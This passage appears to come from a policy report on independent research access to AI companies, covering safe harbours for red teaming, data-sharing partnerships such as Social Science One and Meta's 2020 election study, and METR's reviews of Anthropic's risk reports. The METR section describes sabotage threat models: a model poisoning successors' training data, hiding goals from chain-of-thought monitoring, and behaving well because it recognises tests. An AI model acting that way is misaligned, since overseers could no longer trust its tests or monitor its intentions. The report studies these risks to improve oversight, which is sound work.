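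Harrington and Vermeulen also recommended an independent body to vet researchers and arrange their access, so that companies would no longer make the final decision. They compared it with the European Union's rules for research on large online platforms. The credit programmes of Anthropic and OpenAI still leave that decision to the companies. Even the internal documents on Harrington and Vermeulen's list were mostly technical, such as descriptions of training data and results of internal tests. A company could have met nearly all their demands without disclosing how it decides whether to release a model.

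### Usage policies, publication rights and delays

To check whether the loosened filter now lets the model help with attacks, the academic in the constructed case would have to send it hundreds of requests for help breaking into computer networks, which the usage policy forbids. Her account would look like a criminal's in the company's monitoring system. Anthropic acts when the share of a customer's prompts that break its rules passes a threshold, so a researcher who sends mostly dangerous requests is more likely to lose her account than one who sends a few among ordinary ones.

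OpenAI also holds researchers to its usage policy, though they can appeal suspensions they think are mistaken. Harrington and Vermeulen cite evidence that Anthropic, Inflection, Midjourney and OpenAI had suspended accounts used for public-interest research, although suspensions seemed fairly rare. Midjourney repeatedly closed the accounts of researchers who were testing whether its image generator copied protected works, and did not refund them.

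Researchers also worry about lawsuits. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer system without authorisation and lets companies sue over some resulting losses. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court treated authorisation as all or nothing, so someone entitled to the information does not violate the provision at issue merely by using it for an improper purpose. A researcher with a valid account who persuades a model to produce forbidden text may therefore have broken only her contract, but Harrington and Vermeulen consider the law unclear enough to discourage research. The Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the act, but this does not stop companies from suing.

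Researchers who receive credits can publish more easily than testers who see a model before release. Neither Anthropic's description of its programme nor OpenAI's FAQ mentions company ownership of the results or a right to read papers before publication. Companies expect much stricter confidentiality from pre-release testers because they worry about leaks.

A study of governance would need a more detailed contract, since much of the evidence would start as the company's property. Universities commonly let a sponsor read a draft for a month or two to protect patents and trade secrets. This is harmless if the contract defines trade secrets narrowly, but not if "confidential information" covers everything the researcher learned inside the company. The contract also has to specify who owns the researcher's notes, because a company that owned them could demand them and find out which employees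 had criticised their managers.

Applying for credits can also delay a project. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December. If an academic applies on 1 April and the next review finishes on 30 June, she can expect her credits between 28 July and 11 August, about four months after applying. At the estimated rate of one major model every 110 days, the model she proposed to test will probably have a successor before the credits arrive. She could avoid the wait by paying for access herself, but OpenAI says it particularly wants to help researchers with little money, who may be unable to do so.

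If the company withdraws the model before her paper appears, other researchers will need special permission to check her results.

### The safe harbour proposal

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed that AI companies should promise not to sue researchers for red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. The promise would cover researchers who act in good faith and follow set rules for reporting what they find. Companies would also protect those researchers' accounts from bans.

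Harrington and Vermeulen describe how the account protection could work. A researcher registers her identity and plan before she begins. If the company's monitoring system flags her account, a reviewer compares her prompts with the plan and checks whether she has reported any flaws properly. She can appeal a suspension to independent reviewers, who must answer within a fixed time. Longpre and colleagues also suggested giving several outside organisations their own access keys. Each organisation would authorise researchers in its network and take responsibility for any misuse.

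If researchers were exempt, criminals would claim to be researchers too. Anthropic says it can't exempt people who receive free credits because the programme has to remain manageable at a high volume. Outside organisations could do much of the checking, but the company would have to trust their judgement, and a stolen key could cause harm before anyone noticed. That concern is serious for tests involving cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it is a weak reason to ban someone who is testing whether a model gives worse advice to women.

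Companies have relaxed their usual enforcement before. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, Anthropic, Cohere, Google and OpenAI supplied models through special connections designed not to ban people for inappropriate prompts. The 2,244 participants worked on secure laptops and had a process for reporting flaws. Such an exemption is therefore technically possible, but companies can control a supervised room much more easily than hundreds of university offices.

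In 2024 Harrington and Vermeulen found that OpenAI explicitly promised legal protection for authorised security research that followed its rules. Anthropic offered partial protection and kept the right to decide who had acted in good faith. These promises covered security flaws. Harrington and Vermeulen could not find a clear legal safe harbour for research on harmful or biased answers at any of the six companies they examined.

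Anthropic has since adopted parts of the idea. Its Model Safety Bug Bounty Program rewards research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. An academic who works closely with an Anthropic employee can also ask that person to start an internal process for an exemption from the usage policy. OpenAI offers appeals after a suspension. Neither Anthropic, in its description of its credit programme, nor OpenAI, in its FAQ, promises an independent reviewer or a deadline for a decision.

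Anthropic's exemption also favours people with contacts, since its written conditions require applicants to have a close working relationship with an employee. A critic of the company may struggle to find an employee willing to vouch for her. Longpre and colleagues had earlier reported a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into that company's programmes.

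Even a complete safe harbour would protect only research on models. An academic could test a filter that a company had loosened without risking her account, but an engineer who told her why the product team loosened it could still lose his job.

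## Joint research on company data in social media and vehicle emissions

AI companies' programmes for academics do not include the companies' own records. Some social media companies and vehicle makers have gone further and supplied data or money for research into the harm their own products might do. These projects had written terms, and some of the projects went wrong publicly, so they are useful evidence about which terms protect independent research.

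### A commission between the company and the researchers

The political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily designed the best-known model. Their paper, *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (2019), starts from the problem that no company wants to give one person both full information and freedom to publish. Companies let employees and consultants see everything relevant to a question, but usually insist on approving what they publish. Outside academics can publish what they like, but companies show them very little.

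King and Persily's solution is to give these privileges to different academics. A commission of senior scholars signs confidentiality agreements and can then ask the company about any data, policy or system relevant to an agreed topic. Its members give up the right to publish freely on what they learn. They work out which questions the company's data could answer, announce a competition, and choose the winners after peer review. The winners receive a particular dataset and can publish without the company's approval. The commission vouches for the data and must say publicly if the company withholds something the commission needs.

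The company keeps a good deal of control. It chooses the general topic, helps appoint the commission's chairs, and can block a project that would break the law, affect a court case, invade privacy or expose proprietary information. King and Persily concede that few companies would support research designed solely to evaluate their own actions. Facebook described the first project as "entirely prospective" and focused on upcoming elections, which steered researchers away from its decisions around the 2016 election.

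### Social Science One and Facebook

King and Persily set up Social Science One to run the model, with Facebook as its first partner. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress about the plan and said he hoped for first results by the end of the year, according to The New York Times' *Ahead Of 2020, Facebook Falls Short On Plan To Share Data* (2019). A scandal had just broken over an academic passing Facebook users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook badly needed to look open, but it also had a new reason to fear sharing data with academics.

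Eight foundations with different political leanings agreed to pay for the research. They pooled their money so that no grant came from a single foundation, and they had no vote on who received the grants. The first dataset was to describe web links shared on Facebook, including what kinds of people had seen each link.

Facebook could not deliver the full dataset on time. In an early progress report, Social Science One announced that researchers would first get a reduced version without the figures on who had seen each link. It said it had a duty to tell the public if Facebook broke the agreement, but did not believe Facebook was trying to hide embarrassing data. Facebook was building new privacy systems, and its lawyers were worried about European data protection law and an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission.

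Nelson (2019), in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*, reported that by August 2019 the 83 scholars the funders had agreed to support had only part of the promised data, and that some could not complete their projects. The funders gave Facebook until 30 September to supply the rest. Facebook missed the deadline, and the funders ended their support for the programme at the end of the year. Omidyar Network, one of the eight funders, had made its $1.35 million conditional on progress and never paid it. Drinkwater, a director there, called Facebook's failure to deliver the data in time the biggest single reason the project did not succeed.

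In December 2019 the chairs and European advisers of Social Science One called the situation "untenable" in a public statement. Criticising the company was the only power the commission had. It couldn't fine Facebook or obtain the data from anyone else.

In February 2020, Facebook released the full dataset, which covered 38 million links that had each been shared publicly more than 100 times. In *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, King and Persily wrote that they had expected the work to take two months, but it had taken twenty. They disagreed with Facebook's reading of privacy law, but pointed out that Facebook, which had just paid a $5 billion fine, would bear the cost if they were wrong. They also confirmed that Facebook had kept its promise not to choose the researchers or approve their papers.

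The two sides settled the privacy dispute with a method called differential privacy, which adds random noise to figures so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data. If 240 women in one age group saw a link, the released figure might be 251 or 228, and a reader who knew 239 of them could not use it to find out about the last one. Noise of that size hardly matters in a count of two million, but it can badly distort a count of 20. King and Persily accepted that the method would make some valid questions about small groups impossible to answer.

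The project produced research. The Hewlett Foundation's *Taking stock of an initial project to understand social media’s impact* projected that the grants would support 29 projects by more than 140 scholars. But an independent evaluation commissioned by Hewlett concluded that it had been premature to fund research before anyone knew whether the data would arrive.

### The missing half of American users

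In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher and one of the European advisers, noticed that the dataset did not match figures Facebook had published elsewhere. Facebook then admitted a serious mistake. *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021) reported that the US data covered only about half of Facebook's US users, those whose activity made their political leanings clear. At least 110 researchers had received the data, according to a news report reposted on Slashdot as *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. Persily called the error "a fundamental breach of promises Facebook made to the research community".

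In an addendum to their paper on bias in the dataset, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) measured how much the mistake had affected their work by comparing the dataset with a representative sample of web users.

| Source of the estimate, December 2018 | Share of clicks on Facebook links that went to fake news |
|---|---|
| Representative sample | 2.5% |
| Facebook's dataset with half of American users missing | 10% |
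| Facebook's corrected dataset | 7% |

The mistake made Facebook look worse than it was, which is some evidence against deliberate deception. The corrected figure is still almost three times too high. Allen and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to the rule that a link needed at least 100 public shares to be included, because people who see a fake news link are more likely to share it publicly. So the rule distorted this estimate more than the mistake did, but researchers knew about the rule and could correct for it. They had no reason to correct for the missing users, because they believed those users were in the data.

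The commission was responsible for certifying the data, but it missed the error. Its access to Facebook's staff and systems did not amount to an audit, in which someone traces a sample of records back to their source. In their 2019 statement, the chairs and advisers had asked public authorities to help develop independent checks on platform data, because every finding depended on trusting that the company's data were complete. Nobody had set up such a check when Giglietto noticed the discrepancy.

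### Meta's study of the 2020 election

In Facebook's next large project, company researchers and academics worked as one team to study how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election. (The company renamed itself Meta in 2021.) The team included 17 independent academics, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics.

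The academics had the final say on the analysis plans and on the text of the papers they led. Meta paid for the research but did not pay the academics, and it could object to a publication only on legal or privacy grounds. Its staff ran the experiments and handled the raw data, which the academics could not access. At the launch, Facebook (2020) promised open-access papers, informed consent from participants, and de-identified data that other researchers could use to check the results. The team also pre-registered its studies, recording its hypotheses and methods in advance so that readers would notice if either side later dropped an unwelcome result.

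The experiments changed what randomly chosen volunteers saw, then compared their behaviour and survey answers with those of users whose feeds stayed the same:

- One experiment replaced the usual feed, which an algorithm ranks, with posts in order of time. According to a summary of *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), people spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook.
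- Another removed posts that other users had reshared. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quotes the finding that this did not reduce polarisation, and that it lowered people's political knowledge.
- A third cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. People saw a wider range of sources, but their political attitudes and belief in misinformation did not change, as Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023) reports.
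- A fourth, which Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) described in a working paper, removed political advertisements for six weeks before the election from the feeds of some of the roughly 63,000 participants. It found no detectable effect on turnout, polarisation or opinions of the candidates.

Stroud concluded in Fortune (2023) that algorithms strongly shape what people experience on the platforms, but that popular proposals for changing them did not sway political attitudes. This does not mean that social media has no effect on politics. Most participants had used the platforms for years, the experiments lasted three months at most, and everyone around the participants kept their normal feeds, so the experiments can't show what would happen if a whole country's feeds changed.

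Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, watched the project from the start as an unpaid independent observer. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, and University of Wisconsin–Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views* reports that he thought Meta had mostly kept its promises. Yet he argued that the project should not be a model for others, calling it "independence by permission from Meta" in a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics needed Meta's agreement to study the platform and relied on its staff to tell them what data existed. A team in that position can answer its own questions honestly without ever learning of data that would have prompted better ones.

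### The algorithm that changed during the experiment

A dispute in 2024 showed how much this dependence could matter. The experiment with the time-ordered feed began in late September 2020. At the start of November, Facebook made 63 emergency changes to its news feed to reduce the spread of false claims about the election, according to University College Dublin, where one of the study's critics now works. The comparison group, meant to show the effects of Facebook's usual algorithm, therefore had one algorithm before the election and a stricter one after it.

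In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected that the original paper's conclusions did not account for Facebook's emergency changes to its algorithm. They estimated that the changes cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%, Courthouse News reported. Readers of the original paper might have concluded that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from untrustworthy news better than a time-ordered feed does, when the experiment had partly measured the algorithm with the emergency changes in place.

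Because feeds were randomly assigned, the experiment still compared them fairly during those months despite the objection, and Facebook had said publicly in 2020 that it was taking temporary measures. Treating those months as typical is harder to defend. The critics also pointed out that a company can learn from pre-registration what researchers will measure, but does not have to announce changes to its algorithm. They did not show that Facebook made the changes to influence the study, and the risk of unrest after the election is a much simpler explanation, but an outside team would have struggled to tell which was the reason.

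The hypothetical case has the same weakness. If academics had been testing the AI model's filter when the product team loosened it, their average would have combined results from two different filters. A contract could require the company to keep a dated log of every change to the system under study and give the researchers that log before they publish.

### The Health Effects Institute

American vehicle makers have helped to pay for research on air pollution for more than 40 years through the Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit founded in 1980. When the institute published its *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* in 2000, it typically received half its money from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and half from 28 makers and sellers of vehicles and engines. The money goes to the institute, so researchers do not depend on any one company. An independent board governs the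 institute. One scientific committee develops the research programme and selects studies. A separate committee, which has no role in selecting them, reviews the results and publishes a commentary with them.

In 1997, the EPA relied partly on two studies to set new limits on fine particles in the air. The Harvard Six Cities study had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A larger American Cancer Society study had found a difference of 17%. Industry representatives and members of Congress demanded the data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard and the cancer society asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis.

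The institute appointed an expert panel to oversee the work. It excluded anyone who had been affiliated with the studies, but did not automatically exclude people who had taken a public position on the new limits. Two of the nine panel members, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of this kind of research. Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. After checking for advocacy on the limits and close ties to the original researchers, the panel chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

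A written agreement of March 1998 gave Krewski's team access to the original data in a secure computing facility. The original researchers kept ownership of their data, answered questions and could publish comments beside the results, but they took no part in the reanalysis. Auditors checked a sample of the data and found a few errors that made no material difference. The auditors could not check the air quality data in the cancer society's study, so the team built a new dataset from historical records and got essentially the same results.

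Krewski's team put the difference in death rates at 28% for the Six Cities study and 18% for the cancer society's, very close to the original figures. It then tried many other statistical models and still found a link between particles and deaths. The link was stronger among people who had not finished high school, and weaker when the team accounted for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. The institute's reviewers agreed that more than one pollutant might be responsible.

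This is good evidence that a body can take half its money from an industry and still publish a result the industry would not have wanted. The result did not settle the political argument, though. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes how critics attacked the Six Cities work as "secret science" because the health records remained confidential.

The case is weaker evidence that companies will hand over their own records, because the disputed data belonged to a university and a charity. Industry wanted to see the academics' files, the reverse of the situation in AI.

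### The tobacco industry's research council

Companies can also fund research jointly to prolong doubt about the harm their products cause. In 1954 American tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, and promised the public an impartial inquiry into smoking and health. It had a board of respected scientists and gave grants to university researchers, who could usually publish what they found. Much of the work was sound, but it often dealt with the general biology of cancer rather than the effects of cigarettes. Company lawyers chose some "special projects" for their value in court. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), a federal judge found that the industry had used the council to prolong a false controversy over whether smoking caused disease.

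The council's grant holders were about as free to publish as the academics in the Meta study. This did little to inform the public about cigarettes, because the industry could fund research on other questions.

### Five points of comparison

| | Social Science One | Meta's 2020 study | Health Effects Institute reanalysis | Tobacco research council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the question? | Facebook agreed the topic; the commission and applicants chose the questions | Academics and Meta staff, with the academics deciding the plans | An expert panel and the chosen team, after public consultation | The council's scientists, with lawyers choosing some projects |
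| Who held the data? | Facebook | Meta | Harvard and the cancer society, which gave the team access | Mostly the grant holders; the companies kept their own research |
| Who paid? | Foundations | Meta, though it did not pay the academics | Government and industry, through the institute | Tobacco companies |
| Who could stop publication? | Nobody, once Facebook had released the data | Meta, on legal or privacy grounds only | No funder | Usually nobody, though lawyers controlled some special projects |
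| Who could check that the data were complete? | The commission in principle, but it missed a large error | Only Meta | Independent auditors, for most of the data | Nobody outside the companies |

Contracts between companies and academics usually focus on who can stop publication. The two Facebook projects did well on that point, but ran into trouble because Facebook controlled the data. Of the four cases, only the reanalysis of the Six Cities study had outsiders systematically compare the data with the original records.

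### What could work for AI companies

Several of these features need only a company's consent. An AI company could pay into a common fund and let others choose the projects, which would be more independent than the current grants, whose recipients it chooses itself. Academics could screen one another for conflicts of interest, as the institute did, and include known critics in the oversight. The company could have the right to comment alongside the results but not to change them. A standard contract could save each university months of negotiation.

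King and Persily's commission would need a larger change to suit research on governance. In their model, the people who see a company's policies and decisions can't publish freely, and the people who can publish see only data. This is a sensible trade-off for research on elections, because the data contain the answer. But the answers to questions about governance are mostly in the policies and decisions, which the researchers free to publish wouldn't see.

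A commission could get around this by extracting data from the confidential records. In the constructed case, its members would read the committee's minutes and list each release in a table, with the date, the test results the committee saw, the job titles of those who approved it, any dissent, and later changes to the safeguards. Independent researchers would receive the table and could publish what they found. They might find, for example, that the committee approved every model within two days of seeing the results. The commission would not share the attack tasks or the names.

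Differential privacy would be little help here. Random noise barely changes a count of millions of clicks, but a company may make only a dozen major release decisions a year, and a table that randomly changed some approvals to refusals would be useless. The commission would have to protect people by leaving out details, which would raise the same difficulties that interviewers face.

It would also have to check that the table was complete. This is easy for public releases, since anyone can list the models a company has launched. For models that only staff use, auditors could sample the company's computer access logs and ask to see the approval for each model they found. The auditors of the Six Cities data did roughly the same. Without this check, a company could leave out its worst decisions, by accident or on purpose.

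Other features depend on a regulator. Vehicle makers knew the EPA would set limits on pollution whether or not they helped pay for research, so they had a reason to want evidence both sides would accept. The institute also timed its reanalysis to inform the agency's next review of those limits. AI companies have much less reason to pay for a study of their decisions if no official will use it. King and Persily eventually asked governments to require platforms to share data, because voluntary sharing left Facebook with all the legal risk. European law now gives researchers a right to request some platform data. In Britain, Smart Data Research UK (2026) was still recommending routes to such access in September 2026. These measures concern social media data, so they would not give researchers access to an AI company's committee papers.

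The Six Cities method also relied on a subject that changes slowly. Krewski's team published seven years after the original study, and the team's results still mattered because people were breathing much the same mixture of pollutants. The first papers from Meta's study appeared almost three years after the election. In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Giglietto's notes on a critique by the political scientist Kevin Munger include the objection that platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat such experiments. AI companies replace their models so often that a joint study of one model's behaviour would face the same problem, though a study of who approves releases, and on what evidence, would probably stay relevant for longer.

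## Outside reviews of companies' own risk reports

A risk report is a company's written argument about how much risk its models pose. Since 2025, Anthropic has let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, read unredacted versions of its risk reports and publish criticism of them. METR's five reviews, published between October 2025 and November 2026, show what an outsider can learn by starting from the company's own account. The reviews deal mostly with the models and only occasionally with the people who decide what to do with those models.

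### Checking an argument and checking the facts

A company's staff write the risk report and mark what they want to remove from the public version. An outside reviewer promises confidentiality, receives the unredacted text and perhaps some supporting material, and sends questions. The company answers and often revises the report. The reviewer then publishes a judgement on whether the evidence supports the report's conclusion, and sometimes on whether the redactions were reasonable. The company usually reads the review before it is published.

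Suppose the company in the constructed case reports that its new model completes only one of ten attack tasks when the filter is on, and concludes that the risk of a serious cyberattack is low. Even if every number in the report is correct, a careful reviewer can object from the report alone that ten tasks are very few, that staff may be using the model without the filter, and that a skilled attacker might get around the filter.

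An outside reviewer can't tell from a risk report's text whether the safety team tested the version the company released, or whether the product team has since loosened a filter. To find out, she would need the test and configuration logs, and ideally the chance to rerun the test. A reviewer who agrees with a risk report may therefore mean only that its conclusion follows if the company's facts are correct.

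### The pilot review of October 2025

Anthropic presented its first report of this kind as practice for future obligations under its safety policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considered whether the Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged the risk very low but not negligible. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or sabotaging safety research.

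According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the review ran from 20 August to late October. METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and samples of data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour. It also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions the review would depend on, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability.

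METR agreed that the risk was low. It disagreed mainly about whether Opus 4 could pursue bad goals almost by instinct, without spelling them out in its chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. If so, Anthropic could monitor that text and still miss those goals.

One item on the checklist shows how a reviewer's question can lead a company to correct a claim the reviewer cannot check. Penalising a model for writing down bad intentions may teach it only to stop writing them down, while it still has them. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. METR could not have found the mistake itself, but when it asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. In another case, METR had to take Anthropic's word because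 it could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen their employer's answers to the checklist. This is a good design because staff can't easily support a false answer they haven't read. But METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is very little evidence either way. One of METR's few questions about governance was whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage.

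METR's opinion on the redactions was more useful to readers because METR had seen both the redacted and unredacted versions. It found the removed passages small, clearly marked and reasonable to withhold. However, the procedure as a whole relied on Anthropic's good faith. A company that wanted to deceive its reviewer could have answered the checklist falsely, and one interview would probably not have revealed this.

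### The reviews of March and May 2026

Anthropic's next report covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) received a version that included five passages missing from the public one, along with other internal material. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis. It worried that the model might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed.

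METR added that its confidence was partly based on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about risk, but it is available only after a release, so it could not have informed the decision to release the model.

Anthropic revised the report in response. METR reviewed both versions and advised readers to rely on its review of the original. This was an improvement on the 2025 pilot review. An earlier draft of that review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, but the published version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. The fixes were useful, but anyone who reads only a review of the final version will think the company's first attempt was better than it was.

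In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim, and that it would probably have disagreed with the claim if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the claim because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

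Anthropic again prepared changes, and METR covered them in an updated review.

### The staff survey

Much of METR's criticism in May concerned Anthropic's survey of its own staff about their use of the model. METR thought the results were little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no when it summarised the results.

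An invented example shows the effect of a missing answer. Suppose a company asks 20 of its researchers whether a model could replace an entry-level colleague. Nineteen say no and one leaves the question blank. The last column below gives the largest share of *all* the company's researchers who could believe the answer is yes. If the share were any larger, the chance of getting so few yes answers in the sample would be below 5%.

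| What the company does with the blank | Yes answers | Share of all researchers who might say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as a no | 0 of 20 | Up to 14% |
| Leaves it out | 0 of 19 | Up to 15% |
| Asks again, and the person says yes | 1 of 20 | Up to 22% |

Counting the missing answer as a no barely changes the statistics unless that person would have said yes. But it changes the reported result from "nobody said yes" to "everybody said no", and in a survey this small the one person who didn't answer might be the one with doubts. The sample is a bigger problem, because even on the most favourable reading, one in seven researchers could think the model was ready to replace a colleague. That calculation also assumes that the company picked the 20 at random, which it may not have done.

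Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a later Anthropic survey about its Mythos Preview model, in which one of 18 researchers thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist. With a sample that small, one person changing their answer would move the result by almost six percentage points.

The yes-or-no question also hides partial progress. A researcher who thinks the model can do a tenth of the job gives the same answer as one who thinks it can do nine-tenths, so a company could move from the first situation to the second within a year while the survey still showed no yes answers. METR recommended more detailed answer options, a larger sample and different framing, and it wanted Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

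Staff who answer such a survey know the model well, but they also work for the company and may guess how it will use their answers. It is hard to say which way this biases the result. Enthusiasts may exaggerate what the model can do, while staff who expect a yes to trigger new restrictions may say no.

Answers to questions about productivity are even harder to interpret. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because one person's gain does not translate directly into faster progress for the company.

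Suppose a researcher spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and AI makes her 12 times faster at that and no faster at anything else. She now finishes the week's work in a little over 25 hours, which makes her about 1.6 times as productive overall. She may also be counting work she would not have done by hand. METR (2026) points out that many developers now run several AI agents at once, so the time taken on each task no longer measures their output well.

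People can be wrong even about whether AI tools speed them up or slow them down. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but that doesn't make their users better at judging their own speed.

### Two reviews of the same report

METR reviewed two sections of the risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026, and had very different access for each. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". The section rests on eight numbered claims, one of which is that Anthropic has considered the right threats. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review of this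 risk assessment by Claude, the company's own model.

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summarized the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published on 5 November. It was part of a separate 11-week assessment at Anthropic, so METR could compare what the company had written with extensive internal data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might well have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. KSL quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of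 acceleration that was occurring".

A reviewer with only the August report could have criticised its reasoning about acceleration, but could hardly have known that it understated the facts. The two reviews covered different subjects, so they are not a controlled comparison. Still, the November finding is the strongest sign in the series that access to data can change a reviewer's conclusion.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied the same day. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its policy. He acknowledged that heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and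 could help others go faster. He did not respond to the criticism that the August report had understated the acceleration.

METR gave its verdict on the July models 113 days after the date the verdict referred to. By then, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, according to The Indian Express.

### How independent the reviews are

METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic in public. It rejected the company's evidence in May and found in November that a public report had understated a trend that matters for safety. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for this work, though AI companies give it free access to their models. In August 2026 METR announced that it had received funding commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, so it is unlikely to need a company's money soon. It still depends on companies for access to unredacted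 reports.

Anthropic also deserves some credit for letting unfavourable reviews be published when it could have ended the arrangement or, at least in October 2026, used a veto. But METR agreed in each review that the risk was low. Nobody has seen how Anthropic would respond to a review that found high risk shortly before an important launch. A vetoed review might also never become public, so published reviews are a poor guide to how companies use a veto.

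Redaction rights are less dangerous if the reviewer can say when a company has used them. In November METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. Readers still couldn't check those findings, but they knew where they had to rely on METR's judgement.

Anthropic's control over the subject of the review is harder to fix with a contract. Anthropic decided what the risk reports would argue and supplied most of the evidence. METR could ask for more evidence, and doing so in 2025 helped, but it had to know what to ask for. If the company in the constructed case never mentioned the loosened filter, a reviewer might not think to ask about it.

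Someone other than management could choose the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help appoint the company's board, may request an outside review of the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, but had not done so when he wrote. The company's own commitment is weak. Version 3.0 of its safety policy, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says only that Anthropic will "work towards a practice of" seeking public outside reviews. The company can stop seeking them whenever it likes unless a law requires them.

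### Other companies and academic reviewers

METR's list of publications up to 5 November 2026 contains no comparable review of another company's risk report. The closest is an October 2025 review for OpenAI. In it, METR made recommendations about the company's safety experiments on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and described how OpenAI had followed them up. Such advice can improve the evidence, but it does not assess a company's finished argument that its models are safe. The list covers only METR's own work, so other evaluators or universities may have done comparable reviews.

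No university group wrote any of the five reviews of Anthropic, although academics could do much of this work. Anyone who had designed surveys could have spotted a small sample, a crude yes-or-no question or a blank counted as a no, without confidential information about how Anthropic trains its models. A team could start with the public version of a risk report, which it can review without permission. It would need a company's invitation to review the unredacted version, and would have to work quickly, since METR finished its first review in about ten weeks.

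## Independent assessments using internal company data

A reviewer of a risk report starts with an argument the company has already written. In three assessments published between May and November 2026, METR instead started with questions and asked companies for the internal data it needed to answer them. The companies supplied material such as results from unreleased models, records of AI systems' actions, and interviews with staff. In the constructed case, an assessor with this access could ask for the filter's configuration log even if the company had never mentioned a change to the filter.

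All three assessments were voluntary, and the companies kept a good deal of control over what METR could publish. The assessments mainly covered AI systems and the pace of research, so their findings about governance were mostly incidental.

### Four companies and one public report

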